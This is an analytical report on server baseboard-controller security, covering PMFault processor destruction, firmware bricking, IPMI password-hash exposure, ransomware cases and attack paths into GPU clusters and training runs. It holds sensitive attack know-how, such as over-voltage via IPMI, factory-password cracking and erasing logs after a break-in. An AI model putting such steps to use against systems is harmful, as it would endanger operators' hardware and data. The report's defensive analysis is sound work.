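Eclypsium's *Insecure Firmware Updates in Server Management Systems*, from September 2018, reported that Supermicro's X8 to X11 servers installed BMC firmware without checking for a signature. The X10 used only checksums, which do not stop an attacker. On the X11, Supermicro encrypted small parts of the image, but anyone could find the keys in the firmware. In less than two hours, Eclypsium's researchers found the keys and built an altered image that gave them full control of an X11 controller.

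An attacker on the host needed no BMC login to install such an image. Over the network, they needed the BMC's administrator password.

That December, Eclypsium showed how an attacker could use this kind of access to destroy a server's firmware. *Remotely Bricking a Server* describes a filmed demonstration in which an attacker who has already broken into the host installs altered BMC firmware with the normal update tools. Once triggered, the added code erases the host's start-up firmware and essential parts of the BMC's own. The server can no longer start, and the BMC that an administrator would normally use to rescue it no longer works.

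Eclypsium did not name the server's maker in that article. SecurityWeek said the demonstration used the Supermicro flaws, and *PMFault* discusses it with the same Supermicro research, so the server was almost certainly a Supermicro.

The damage can be repaired, although Eclypsium called it permanent and irrecoverable. Its own September article describes how a technician can attach a programming device to the flash chips on the motherboard and write the original firmware back. The processor, memory and disks are unharmed. Eclypsium was probably right that most organisations could not do this themselves, and the work would be far harder across a whole fleet of servers.

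The company also warned that an attacker could disable an entire data centre by setting the code to run on every server at a chosen time. The concern is reasonable where thousands of servers are the same model, but the demonstration involved one server.

There is no well-documented case of an attacker bricking servers through their BMCs. In Dark Reading's *How to Remotely Brick a Server*, Eclypsium's Loucaides said attackers had already put corrupted or non-working firmware on server components. He was talking about server components generally, so his remark does not show that anyone had done it through a BMC.

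Supermicro responded to the 2018 report by adding signature checks, though owners of X10 and X11 servers at first had to ask the company for them. The checks block the method in the demonstration, but Binarly later used administrator rights on the BMC to get altered firmware past the checks on newer Supermicro boards. An attacker who can install firmware that hides in a controller can probably also install firmware that erases the controller, and the erasing kind is easier to write.

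### How PMFault destroyed two processors

Corrupted firmware leaves the hardware intact, but Chen and Oswald found that an attacker could use software to destroy the processor on a Supermicro X11SSL-CF board. Their test server had an Intel Xeon E3-1220 v6 processor and an ASPEED AST2400 as its BMC.

A processor normally requests the voltage it needs from its voltage regulator over a dedicated connection. Server regulators often have a second connection, the Power Management Bus (PMBus), which lets other components monitor and adjust the power. On this board, the PMBus was joined to a general management bus that the BMC also used. The regulator could be set to follow instructions from that bus and ignore the processor's requests.

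Two jumpers, small connectors that a technician can move by hand, could have separated the regulator from the bus. Supermicro shipped the board with them in the connected position and did not mention them in the manual.

Intel specifies a maximum of 1.52 volts for this processor. The regulator could supply up to about 3 volts because it had features for overclocking, or running a processor beyond its rated speed. Software could also turn off the regulator's protection against excessive current. *PMFault* reports that the voltage reached about 2.84 volts, almost twice Intel's maximum, for about a millisecond. The processor failed permanently within a few seconds, and the server would not start. Chen and Oswald destroyed a second, identical processor in the same way, then stopped for environmental and financial reasons.

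Two processors are a small sample, but both failed, and so large an excess makes the result easy to believe.

The attacker needs administrator rights on the host, but does not need physical access or a BMC password. Chen and Oswald found three ways to reach the regulator through the BMC:

- installing altered BMC firmware from the host, without a BMC login;
- installing altered BMC firmware over the network, with a BMC login;
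- using an existing IPMI function that passes messages to other chips on the board, either from the host without a BMC login or over the network with one.

The third way does not require altered firmware, so the attacker does not have to pass a signature check. Chen and Oswald suggested that ransomware attackers might use it to threaten to destroy a processor unless the owner paid.

They also tried lowering the voltage, which makes a processor miscalculate. Their target was SGX, an Intel feature that protects selected code and data even from the host's administrator. In 66 of 253 tests, they caused an error that let them work out a private encryption key inside SGX. They needed the BMC because the processor stalled when used to change its own voltage, while the BMC kept running. The hardware survives such an attack, but the owner would have to replace every key that might have leaked.

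### The other boards

Chen and Oswald looked at four more boards, though they could not run the destructive test on any of them.

| Board | What they tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro X11SPG-TF and X11SSE-F | Lowering the processor's voltage | Both servers crashed |
| ASRock E3C246D4I-2T | Switching off the regulator | The server stayed down until someone cut and restored its power |
| Supermicro X12DPi-NT6 | Finding a way to reach the regulator | They found none |

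The researchers had remote access to the two other X11 boards but did not risk breaking them, because a third party owned them. They believed that both boards were equally vulnerable and that the problem affected all of Supermicro's 11th generation. The ASRock board's regulator came from a different manufacturer, and the researchers lacked the documentation to set its voltage precisely. They thought that someone with it might be able to destroy a processor there too.

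Supermicro told Chen and Oswald that the attack did not work on its 12th-generation boards, and gave them an X12DPi-NT6 to test. They confirmed that the BMC verified the signature on new firmware, that a filter in the BMC blocked IPMI messages to the regulator, and that the host had no direct connection to the regulator. They concluded that the board was not directly vulnerable, but cautioned that the BMC's software might still contain unknown flaws.

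Supermicro's security notice, *Voltage Regulator Module (VRM) and Inter-Integrated Circuit (I²C) Overvolting/Undervolting, January 2023* (2023), seems to conflict with that conclusion. It rates the flaw as high severity and lists the X12 line as affected, along with X11, H11 and H12. Supermicro promises new signed BMC firmware for all the affected boards. The company does not explain in the notice why it included X12. It may have listed whole product lines as a precaution, or some X12 boards may have lacked the protections on the one that the researchers examined.

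More recent research also makes Supermicro's assurance about its 12th generation look weaker than it did in 2023. Binarly's researchers got altered firmware past the signature check on another 12th-generation board, the X12STW-F. The message filter is part of the BMC's software, so an intruder who replaced that software could presumably remove the filter too. Nobody has reported trying this, and X12 boards may have other safeguards.

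Chen and Oswald warned that signature checks and secure boot might not be enough, because attackers could find other ways onto the bus. They recommended a regulator with a voltage limit built into its hardware, which would protect the processor even if an attacker had full control of the BMC.

No attack of this kind is known. In a February 2025 assessment included in GCVE (2023), CISA recorded no exploitation and judged that an attacker could not easily automate the attack.

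### Could an attacker do the same through MegaRAC?

Eclypsium said in 2023 that attackers could use the MegaRAC flaws to destroy processors with excessive voltage. It cited a press account of PMFault and reported no experiment of its own. In 2025 it listed over-voltage among the dangers of CVE-2024-54085, again without citing a test on a server running MegaRAC.

On some servers, the two flaws Eclypsium disclosed in 2023 would let an attacker gain the same access as Chen and Oswald without first breaking into the host. CVE-2024-54085 offers a less direct route, because the attacker may need a second flaw to run code.

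An attacker who controls the BMC can use voltage to damage the processor only if the board connects the BMC to the processor's voltage regulator and the regulator accepts a dangerous setting. Both conditions depend on the server maker's choice of wiring and parts, which can differ between two servers that run the same MegaRAC version. Chen and Oswald destroyed processors on a Supermicro board whose BMC software carried ATEN's name, so their result does not show what would happen on a MegaRAC server.

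Over-voltage through MegaRAC is therefore a plausible danger on some servers, but Eclypsium has not identified one where it works. To judge the risk, an owner would need to know how the server's board is wired. Chen and Oswald released a free tool that looks for a connection to the regulator, though it recognises only certain makers' regulators.

### Research since PMFault

Nobody appears to have published a later over-voltage test through a BMC, whether on a newer board, a power supply or a GPU. But recent work suggests that many BMCs can at least communicate with the components that control power.

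Moore catalogued the commands of 19 makers in 2026 and found that 17 had a function for sending messages to other chips in the server. These functions could reach components including power supplies and power-management chips. Chen and Oswald used the same general type of function in their attack without altered firmware. Moore's finding doesn't show that those components would accept a harmful setting, and his slides describe the team's probes of physical servers as read-only.

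Moore also found that the iLO 4 and iLO 5 firmware includes commands that make lasting changes to the identification data on the host's memory modules. A server that could not read this data correctly might fail to start, and the owner might have to rewrite or replace the modules. But Moore described only what the firmware lists, and he cautioned that the access rules a device enforces need to be measured separately.

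A regulator's own firmware might be another target. In *The silent dependency*, a paper for the security firm NCC Group, Davis warns that someone who altered this firmware could change voltages, disable protective features and report false readings. Davis bases the warning on how modern regulators work, so it is more a reason to test them than evidence of damage.

Two studies from 2026 report lasting effects on GPUs or their power equipment, but neither involved a BMC. One of them, *GPUThor*, used Rowhammer, a technique that causes errors in memory by accessing nearby memory very rapidly. The GPUs in the study replace a failing row of memory with a spare, and each section of memory has eight spares. On two of the four GPUs, the attack used up the spares in at least one section, which makes a card eligible for replacement under NVIDIA's policy. One of those two, an A6000, reached that point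 within 18 hours, though its memory may still have been physically sound.

*Bit2Watt* (2026) studied GPU workloads that make a server's power use rise and fall rapidly. It found that they could increase heating in power equipment by about 17.8%, which would wear it out sooner. The extra current could also trip protective switches and cut power to the GPU servers. Both attacks start with software running on the GPUs, so neither is evidence that an intruder could destroy a GPU through a BMC.

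## How many controllers are exposed, and who has attacked them?

About 83,000 BMCs responded to Moore's scan of the public internet in 2026. Two companies' scans that year each found roughly 24,000 devices that would give a password hash to anyone who requested one, a weakness publicly known since 2013. Documented attacks are much rarer, and the evidence for some of them is weak.

### The weaknesses of 2013

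In 2013 the security researcher Dan Farmer published a study of IPMI. Some of the problems he found were in the protocol itself, so they affected controllers from many makers. Moore still tests for three weaknesses from that year:

- The controller gives out a hash of an account's password before login (CVE-2013-4786).
- One of the protocol's security settings, known as cipher zero, turns authentication off, so a valid username is enough to log in.
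- Some controllers accept a login with an empty username.

Owners can turn off the last two, but the IPMI 2.0 specification requires the first. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) points out that a single reply lets an attacker guess passwords offline any number of times, so a defender who watches for repeated failed logins will find none.

In 2013 an attacker often didn't need to guess a controller's password. Rapid7 (2013), a security company, listed the factory passwords of seven popular brands, and only HP gave each controller a random one. The US government's computer emergency team issued an alert about IPMI on 26 July 2013. That month Moore and Rapid7 released tools that tested for all three weaknesses.

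Moore also cites a 2013 census in which Bonkoski, Bielawski and Halderman found about 100,000 exposed controllers and judged roughly 40% of them vulnerable. That November, Rapid7's *Supermicro IPMI Firmware Vulnerabilities* (2013) counted more than 35,000 exposed controllers from Supermicro alone.

No patch has been released for the hash disclosure. Dell's *Data Domain*, a notice about the company's storage appliances, recommends switching off IPMI over the network instead. Volunteers at DIVD, the Dutch institute that had warned iLO owners in January 2022, began notifying owners of servers with the hash flaw in December 2022 and scanned worldwide again a month later, according to the institute's case log.

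### How Moore counted

Moore's team began with Shodan, running 79 searches for different classes of device and merging the results into a list of 170,869 addresses. A scanner then tried 63 ports at each address and classified whatever answered. The Black Hat deck reports 126,151 hosts:

| Type of device | Hosts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | 83,659 | 66.3% |
| Decoy | 27,796 | 22.0% |
| Unclassified | 6,754 | 5.4% |
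| Serial console server | 6,345 | 5.0% |
| Other remote-management equipment | 1,597 | 1.3% |

The decoys, or honeypots, are fake devices that people run to watch attackers. The scanner flagged an address as a honeypot if, for example, it looked like BMCs from two different makers or had at least 12 open ports. The scanner ran no further tests on honeypots, but Moore kept them in the total, which lowers every percentage he gives for the public internet.

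Later tables in the same deck give slightly smaller totals of 125,430 devices and 82,455 controllers. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* gives 86,000 controllers. These differences are too small to matter much.

Many owners probably don't know that their controllers are on the internet. According to Network World, Moore said this usually happens because someone made a mistake. He described servers whose BMC shares a network port with the host. If the controller's settings are reset, it may request a new address from whatever network the port is connected to, and on some servers that network is public.

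According to the Black Hat deck, more hosts answered Redfish (84,765) than IPMI (40,634), and Redfish has flaws of its own. Of the hosts that answered IPMI, 59.4% gave out a password hash and 18.7% accepted an empty username. About half advertised an option to turn authentication off, but only 1.7% completed a login that way, so a scan that checked only advertised settings would have greatly overstated how many controllers allow logins without authentication.

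An attacker may also want to know which server a controller belongs to. Moore's team could match 2,758 of 87,735 controllers to their servers, and needed a valid login for only four of those matches. Some controllers show the server's address to anyone who connects.

Moore compared the public results with a separate sample of 130,448 devices on company networks, nearly all of them BMCs. In this sample, 47.4% of devices gave out a password hash, compared with 18.6% of those on the public internet. The devices belonged to customers of runZero, whose product inventories networks, so the sample may not be typical of companies in general.

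### The share open to easy takeover

Moore estimated how many devices an attacker could easily take over, first using flaws that were already known and then adding his team's findings. His two conference decks give different figures:

| Deck | Public internet, before | Public internet, after | Company networks, before | Company networks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hat | 2.0% | 22.9% | 8.3% | 29.2% |
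| DEF CON | 8% | 21% | 12% | 30% |

The Black Hat deck counts devices that an attacker could take over without a credential. According to Moore's note on the slide, the DEF CON deck also counts devices with default or weak passwords. This broader definition probably explains the DEF CON deck's higher "before" figures, but it should also have raised the public "after" figure, which is lower. The two decks must therefore also differ in their data or method.

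Decoys affect the comparison between public and company networks, because the company sample had none. Removing them from the Black Hat total raises the public "after" figure from 22.9% to about 29%, almost the same as on company networks. The public "before" figure rises only to about 2.5%, still well below the company figure of 8.3%.

Owners and attackers have had years to find internet-exposed controllers with well-known flaws, so many have probably been fixed, broken or taken offline. Moore calls this survivor bias. Nobody had been looking for the new flaws, and they appear to be about equally common in both places.

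Moore told his DEF CON audience that the "majority of IPMI devices in the world" could now be taken over without a login. That share is higher than 29% mostly because he was counting only IPMI devices. The 28,785 vulnerable public devices in the Black Hat deck would be about 57% of the 50,945 that answered IPMI in the same tables, and the equivalent figure for company networks is 52%. Both percentages are rough, since some of the takeovers may not use IPMI. He also said that an attacker could then take over the host's operating system, but his own results show that this step is much less certain.

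The new flaws went unnoticed for so long partly because few people had looked. Moore knew of only one other finding in the protocol layer between 2013 and his own work, a login bypass in OpenBMC that Google's researchers published in 2021. One of the new flaws came from Supermicro's attempt to fix the old problem of controllers giving out password hashes. Moore found that the feature it added created a way around the login.

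Moore's company released an open-source scanner while most of the flaws were still unpatched. The scanner can run several of the bypasses automatically, which helps owners check their servers but also gives attackers tested code. On 15 September the company disclosed critical login-bypass and privilege-escalation flaws in OpenBMC. According to Network World, the products that use OpenBMC include Supermicro's newest generation, NVIDIA's BlueField, and servers at Google and other large cloud companies.

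### Lava's scan

Lava, an Israeli security company, published a narrower study in July 2026. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reports that 36,872 public hosts answered IPMI on 6 May and that 24,650 of them disclosed a password hash. The figures of 36,000 and 24,000 in news coverage therefore come from the same scan, and the 24,000 hosts are among the 36,000.

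| Count | Answered IPMI | Gave out a password hash |
|---|---|---|
| Lava, May 2026 | 36,872 | 24,650 |
| Black Hat deck, main scan | 40,634 | 24,129 |
| Black Hat deck, later tables | 50,945 | 23,288 |
| DEF CON talk, as reported | About 51,000 | 23,000 to 25,000 |

The two studies agree closely on how many hosts gave out a hash, and this is probably the most reliable number in either study. Both teams used Shodan to find addresses, so the scans weren't fully independent, but each team then got the hashes from the devices themselves.

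The totals for IPMI vary more, perhaps because the scans counted different kinds of reply. Moore's slides show between 36,400 and 37,550 public hosts replying to the two simplest requests, very close to Lava's total. A scan that accepted other kinds of reply, or probed more addresses, would produce a larger count.

It is harder to say whether exposure has fallen since the 2013 census. The counts of around 100,000 exposed controllers then and 83,000 now suggest a modest improvement, but the researchers used different methods, and neither count shows how many BMCs existed in total.

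BTW Media warns against reading Lava's figures as a count of compromised servers. A reachable controller may not return a password hash, an attacker may fail to guess the password from the hash, and a correct guess does not show that anyone has logged in. An address also may not correspond to exactly one server.

Lava found a weak password for the empty username on 6,240 controllers, and a password from a public wordlist for a named account on another 2,340. Together these would be about 35% of the controllers that returned a password hash, which fits Lava's statement that it could recover the passwords for more than 30% of the hashes.

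### Factory passwords

Makers have tried to solve the password problem by giving each server its own factory password, printed on a label, as Supermicro has done since November 2019. A stolen password then opens only one server, but this protects much less if an attacker can collect the password's hash and the password follows a known pattern.

Lava found that modern GPUs are fast enough to try every possible factory password. Supermicro's format allows about 141 trillion passwords, and Lava estimated that eight GPUs would need about an hour to try them all. In Lava's laboratory, eight GPUs searched HPE's shorter format in 32 seconds. Lava also recovered the factory passwords of two current Supermicro servers at an American company that rents out GPU servers and permits such testing. The researchers did not log in, and the company closed the exposure after they reported it. Supermicro told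 Lava that it would consider longer passwords or a wider character set for future hardware.

Moore looked for servers that still used HPE's factory password and found 694, belonging to 84 organisations. Only six were on the public internet. Nearly all the servers had iLO 4 controllers, and 269 ran the last firmware HPE released for iLO 4, so their owners had kept the software up to date but never changed the password.

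He found only one such iLO 5 controller among 4,185 and no iLO 6 among 2,342, but this is weak evidence that owners of newer servers are more careful. HPE has used two formats, one with only digits and one with both letters and digits. Moore's team had searched all of the first but none of the second, which he believes the newer controllers use. Lava's 32-second test suggests that a full search would take little time, and it might well find many more.

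### What the language models did

Moore's team used language models for much of this work. According to the DEF CON deck, 206 sessions between 1 July and 2 August 2026 processed 38 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The models wrote 161 million of these, and the rest was mostly earlier material that they reread during a session.

The team collected 282 firmware versions from 40 makers. The models helped unpack them, translate the machine code into a readable form and search it for flaws. In each pass, the models recorded possible flaws and then tried to disprove them. The team tested the remaining flaws on emulated firmware or real hardware, then measured how common they were on the internet. That measurement used half the tokens, while developing exploits used only 6%.

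The searches produced 620 leads. The team set aside 210 before detailed review, many because they were default passwords, shared keys or flaws that others had already reported. It ended with 123 confirmed findings, of which 9 were critical, 14 were high severity, and the other 100 were medium, low or informational. Not all of these are BMC flaws, because the study included other remote-management equipment. Twenty are in products from Lantronix and Eaton, which sell devices such as serial consoles and power units. By the time of the talks, the team had drafted 35 advisories to eight manufacturers.

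Comparing models helped remove some mistakes, but not all. The team gave eight models the same part of iLO 4's firmware and tracked twelve possible flaws, checking each answer line by line against the code. All eight models reported the same six flaws. Two others were each reported by only one model, and another by only three, so keeping only the flaws that most models reported would have discarded a quarter of the list. Some models also overstated flaws or described security checks that weren't in the code. Moore advises rating severity by hand.

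Moore lists five promising leads that turned out to be wrong. Three had reached a draft advisory, and two had been sent to a vendor with caveats. Ordinary software used in the process could also give misleading results. In 14 of 24 runs, the program that analysed iLO 4's firmware ran out of memory but still reported success.

The models let a small team examine far more firmware than it could have read unaided. But the 620 leads were only a starting point, and the most reliable findings are the minority that the team reproduced on a physical server.

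### Ransomware in 2018 and after

The first well-known attacks on exposed controllers were ransomware attacks in 2018. iTnews' *HPE servers targeted by ransomware criminals* describes an Iranian researcher's screenshot of a ransom notice on an HPE server. The attackers demanded two bitcoin for a tool to decrypt the files.

The screenshot is good evidence that somebody had broken into the controller, because changing the notice on its login page requires access to its settings. It is much weaker evidence that the attackers had encrypted anything. iTnews said they got in by guessing the administrator's password through IPMI, but they could equally have used the iLO 4 flaw from 2017, which many owners had not yet fixed.

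iTnews found 5,040 iLO 4 controllers on the internet at the time. Eclypsium's count almost four years later was 5,126, so the publicity does not seem to have persuaded many owners to disconnect theirs.

Later that year, criminals used IPMI to spread ransomware called JungleSec, which Moore includes in his history of BMC attacks. BleepingComputer reported in December 2018 that several victims with Linux servers blamed exposed IPMI controllers. One had left the factory password in place. The intruders restarted the servers into a maintenance mode that gave them full control, then encrypted the files. This is stronger evidence than the iLO screenshot because several victims gave similar accounts and the method uses ordinary BMC functions. But it relies on what the victims believed had happened, not on a published forensic investigation.

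Lava found another ransom notice in 2026, on the login page of an exposed iLO 4. The attackers demanded 0.3 bitcoin and claimed to have encrypted the server's data, which Help Net Security says nobody has confirmed. Attackers are already targeting exposed controllers, and The Hacker News treats the notice as a sign of this, but the notice may be old. Eclypsium saw signs of ransomware on 44 iLO login pages around the start of 2022, and a message on a neglected controller can stay there for years.

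CISA's listing of the MegaRAC flaw in June 2025 is still the strongest official confirmation of an attack through a BMC, and iLOBleed is still the main case of destructive code running inside the controller.

### Aeroflot

Two groups, Silent Crow and the Belarusian Cyber Partisans, announced the attack on Aeroflot on 28 July 2025. The airline cancelled dozens of flights that day. Russia's Prosecutor General's Office confirmed that a hack had caused the disruption and opened a criminal case.

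The prosecutors' statement makes the break-in close to certain, but the claims about the 7,000 wiped servers and the 100 or so iLO interfaces come only from the hacker groups, which wanted the attack to look as damaging as possible. Aeroflot restored most of its schedule within days, which is hard to reconcile with the loss of nearly all its systems. However, an airline can keep flying with many internal systems down.

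The iLO claim is believable because intruders who control a company's network and its administrators' accounts can often reach the BMCs too, and 100 controllers would not be many for a large airline. Nobody has shown what the groups did with that access, if they had it.

### The disputed Supermicro chips

The most famous story about BMCs and espionage may not be true. In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to Supermicro motherboards during manufacture, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The chips supposedly let the attackers tamper with a server through its BMC.

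Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the report in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. Supermicro then hired an outside firm to test its boards, and in December it announced that the firm had found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting, which relied on anonymous sources, and in 2021 published a longer version of the allegations, which Supermicro also rejected.

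Nobody has publicly produced one of the chips, which is a serious weakness in the story given how many boards were supposedly affected and how many researchers had a reason to look. The attack was technically possible, but a spy who could tamper with a Supermicro board in 2018 could more easily have altered the controller's firmware. Supermicro's controllers of that period accepted altered firmware, which would have given similar access without leaving an extra part on the board for someone to find.

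## How far do these attacks reach in GPU servers?

No attack on an AI cluster through its BMCs is publicly known, although the victims of the MegaRAC attacks are still unknown. The evidence for how far such an attack could reach comes from NVIDIA's documentation and security notices, and from flaws that researchers found in BMC firmware that GPU servers share with ordinary servers. An intruder has more to reach in a GPU server than in an ordinary one, because the GPU board and some of the network cards have their own management controllers.

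### An eight-GPU server

A GPU server usually joins a two-processor host to a separate board with eight GPUs. NVIDIA calls this board HGX, sells it to other server makers, and uses it in its own DGX servers. The board has a second controller, the HGX management controller (HMC), which administrators reach through the server's BMC.

NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* describes what an administrator can do through the BMC of a DGX B300, a recent eight-GPU model. Besides the usual control of accounts, power, start-up order and remote disks, the administrator can:

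- install firmware on the GPU board, the motherboard, the 12 power supplies and the two switches that connect the server's internal devices;
- change the host's firmware settings or reset them to factory defaults;
- set a policy that divides the server's power among its processors, memory and GPUs.

The example inventory on that page lists 66 pieces of firmware. The BMC and the host's start-up firmware each have an external root of trust, and NVIDIA's example of a GPU-board update is a signed package. By default, the B300 installs only firmware newer than its current version, but an administrator can override this, so the default prevents accidental downgrades but does little against someone with a stolen administrator password. Unless the hardware separately blocks old versions, that person could try the kind of downgrade that worked on some Dell, HPE and Supermicro servers.

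AMI's name appears in the sample responses from the B300's BMC, so at least part of its firmware probably comes from AMI. A future AMI flaw could therefore affect NVIDIA's own AI servers as well as those of its customers. The link to AMI does not make the B300 vulnerable to the MegaRAC flaws of 2022 and 2023, which AMI had fixed well before the B300 went on sale.

The host can also reach the BMC over an internal network link. NVIDIA's instructions use a BMC username and password on this link, so control of the host alone should not be enough to get into the BMC this way. The older IPMI channel inside a server is a separate connection and often needs no login.

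### A rack with 72 GPUs

The GB200 is a whole rack that works as one machine. As NVIDIA (2025) describes it, the rack has 18 compute trays, each with two processors and four GPUs. Nine switch trays connect all 72 GPUs through NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. Most of the parts have their own controllers:

| Part | Number per rack | Controllers | What an administrator can do through them |
|---|---|---|---|
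| Compute tray | 18 | A BMC and an HMC | Control power, firmware, accounts and logs, and use the host's console |
| BlueField-3 network card | 36 | A BMC on each card | Restart the card, update its BMC and read its sensors |
| NVLink switch tray | 9 | A BMC | Check the hardware, update firmware and collect logs |
| Power shelf | 8 | A power management controller | Manage power and update firmware |

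The entries for switch trays and power shelves follow Lenovo's *Management options*, which covers the similar GB300 rack. If each tray has one HMC, a GB200 rack would have 81 BMCs and HMCs, plus eight power-shelf controllers. A GB300 rack has fewer because each compute tray has only one BlueField-3 card, according to NVIDIA's *Appendix B*.

An administrator of a compute tray's BMC can cut the host's power without warning, simulate pulling out the power cord, or make the tray stay off after a power failure. NVIDIA warns that forcing the HMC to restart may restart the host or lose data. On the B300, the equivalent HMC restart commands are unavailable "for security reasons".

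The GB200 also has a hardware setting that protects important components from being rewritten. NVIDIA recommends turning it on after updates, but an administrator can turn it off through the BMC, so it would not stop an intruder with an administrator's login. That intruder could also use normal maintenance functions to clear both controllers' event logs and erase the storage that holds the system journal, which would remove much of the evidence of a break-in.

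NVIDIA's design connects the management ports of the compute trays, switch trays, power shelves and top-of-rack switches to one network. The cluster's head node runs the software that controls all of them, and NVIDIA's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist* tells installers to confirm that the head node can reach the BMC network. An attacker who took over the head node might not need a flaw in any BMC. They would probably find working BMC credentials there, since the software uses the BMCs to turn the trays on and off.

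Spare power shelves offer some protection against an attacker who can switch off only a few of them. Each of the eight shelves supplies up to 33 kilowatts and the rack uses about 120, so four are enough to run it. An attacker would have to switch off at least five to overload the rest. Someone with access to the whole management network could switch off all eight, which is also the first step of NVIDIA's normal procedure for a full restart.

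### From the BMC to the GPU board

An intruder who takes over the BMC can ask the HMC to install signed firmware or report temperatures, but should not be able to run other code on it. NVIDIA has disclosed two flaws that broke this separation.

The first, CVE-2024-0114, affects the eight-GPU HGX board for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. According to NIST's *CVE-2024-0114 Detail* (2025), someone with administrator rights on the BMC could become an administrator of the HMC. NVIDIA classified the flaw as a debugging function that gave too much access. UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) listed its severity as 8.1 out of 10.

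The second, CVE-2025-23337, had the same effect on the newer GB200, GB300 and B300. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) gives it a severity score of 6.7, because an attacker needs local access and high privileges. NVIDIA announced a fix on 16 September 2025, about six months after the Hopper flaw became public, according to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025). NVIDIA had evidently not removed this kind of mistake from its next generation of products in time.

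The affected firmware versions in GCVE (2025) are 1.2 for the GB200, 0.6 for the B300 and a 0.8 development release for the GB300. The version numbers below 1.0 suggest that NVIDIA was still developing the B300 and GB300 firmware, so it may have fixed the flaw before many customers received those machines. GB200 owners were more likely to have the flaw in racks that were already running.

Both flaws could lead to code execution, denial of service, privilege escalation, information disclosure and data tampering. This list is standard wording for what an attacker might achieve, and no public demonstration appears to show any of it. Nobody has published a test in which an intruder used an HMC to change what a GPU computes or to damage the GPU.

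An attacker needs BMC administrator rights to use either flaw, which is a real obstacle, but other flaws can grant those rights. On the HPE Cray XD670, which uses NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, CVE-2024-54085 let anyone on the management network create a BMC administrator account. If the server's HMC was also unpatched, the attacker could in principle have continued to the GPU board. Both fixes came out in March 2025, and nobody has reported trying to combine the flaws.

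### Network cards and switches

Cloud companies use BlueField-3 cards to handle storage and network traffic separately from the host. The card's BMC can turn the card on and off, open its console and install new BMC software. NVIDIA tells owners to change the default password before doing anything else.

Moore's team had mixed results with BlueField-3 in its 2026 study. Moore's DEF CON chart separates steps the team demonstrated from steps that work only under certain conditions. The team probably did not test BlueField-3 on real hardware, and its results do not show that an outsider could reach the GPUs.

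Flaws in OpenBMC do affect the card, though. NVIDIA keeps its code in sync with the open-source project, so it can adopt the project's fixes but can also inherit its bugs. runZero named OpenBMC as an affected implementation and did not list NVIDIA separately.

The GPU board is also on the internal management bus that Moore lists as a possible starting point for an attack. The BMC requests a description from each device on the bus without verifying which device replies, and the code that reads the replies contains memory errors. An attacker who had already altered a network card's firmware might use those errors to attack the BMC.

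NVIDIA's security notices from 2026 cover several of these parts:

- In March it fixed CVE-2025-33242 in a small controller for the B300's network hardware, and Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) gives 1.4 as the corrected version. An attacker could put the hardware into a bad state, causing denial of service or data tampering. Tenable's *CVE-2025-33242* (2026) scores it 5.9, because an attack over the network needs high privileges and is complex. CISA knew of no exploitation, according to GCVE (2026).
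- On 28 July it released updates for BlueField and ConnectX network cards, as AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) reported.
- In August it fixed flaws in Cumulus Linux, its operating system for network switches, and in the switch software for the GB300. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) describes one Cumulus flaw as a memory error that could let an attacker run code.

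The August flaws may matter most for the management network. In Lenovo's GB300 rack, the switch that connects the management ports runs Cumulus Linux. An intruder who controlled that switch could interfere with the traffic of every BMC in the rack and remove the separation that protects them. AhnLab does not report such an attack.

### GPU servers affected by these flaws

| Product | Flaw | What an attacker needs | Evidence |
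|---|---|---|---|
| HPE Cray XD670 | CVE-2024-54085 | Network access to the BMC | Eclypsium bypassed the login on a real server |
| Supermicro H13DSG-OM, for AMD's MI300X | A signature flaw from September 2025 | BMC administrator rights | Supermicro lists the board; Binarly tested other boards |
| NVIDIA HGX with eight Hopper GPUs | CVE-2024-0114 | BMC administrator rights | NVIDIA's notice |
| NVIDIA GB200, GB300 and B300 | CVE-2025-23337 | BMC administrator rights | NVIDIA's notice |
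| NVIDIA HGX and DGX B300 | CVE-2025-33242 | High privileges | NVIDIA's notice |

The table leaves out many products. In January 2024, NVIDIA published a notice covering 11 flaws in the DGX H100 and A100, which it rated critical. It published another that month for the BMCs on BlueField-2 and BlueField-3. Server makers also sell dozens of GPU server models with firmware from AMI, Supermicro or OpenBMC, and they rarely say in their notices which affected machines people use for AI.

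The best test on a GPU server is still Eclypsium's bypass on the XD670, but Eclypsium did not go on to attack the GPUs.

### Stopping a training run

Training a large model uses thousands of GPUs. Each group processes part of the data, and the groups regularly combine their results before continuing. If one server goes offline, the others have to wait, and usually the whole job stops and restarts. An attacker can therefore interrupt the whole run by switching off one server.

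Large training runs already survive frequent failures. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported on 54 days of training with 16,384 H100 GPUs. The job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours, and Meta attributed about 78% of these stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Even so, the cluster spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Meta's software regularly saved checkpoints of the model's state and restarted the job from the latest one.

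If the operator saves checkpoints every *T* minutes and a restart takes *R* minutes, a stop at a random moment wastes on average *T*/2 + *R* minutes of the whole cluster's time. If *T* and *R* are both ten, each stop wastes 15 minutes, and eight stops a day would waste about 8% of the run. That is roughly consistent with Meta's experience, although these figures are illustrative and not Meta's own.

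An intruder who caused one extra stop a day would waste about 1% of the run, and the stop could easily be mistaken for an ordinary failure. To do serious harm, they would have to cause many more stops, which would lead somebody to look for a common cause. In this example, a stop every 20 minutes would prevent the run from completing another checkpoint.

Operators can also remove a server that keeps failing. NVIDIA's Mission Control software is designed to isolate faulty equipment, move the work to healthy servers and restart the job automatically. NVIDIA gives no failure figures for this, but the method would probably defeat an attack through one BMC. It would not help if the attacker controlled more BMCs than the operator had spare servers. If the servers are identical and share a management network, one stolen password or one flaw could give an attacker control of that many BMCs.

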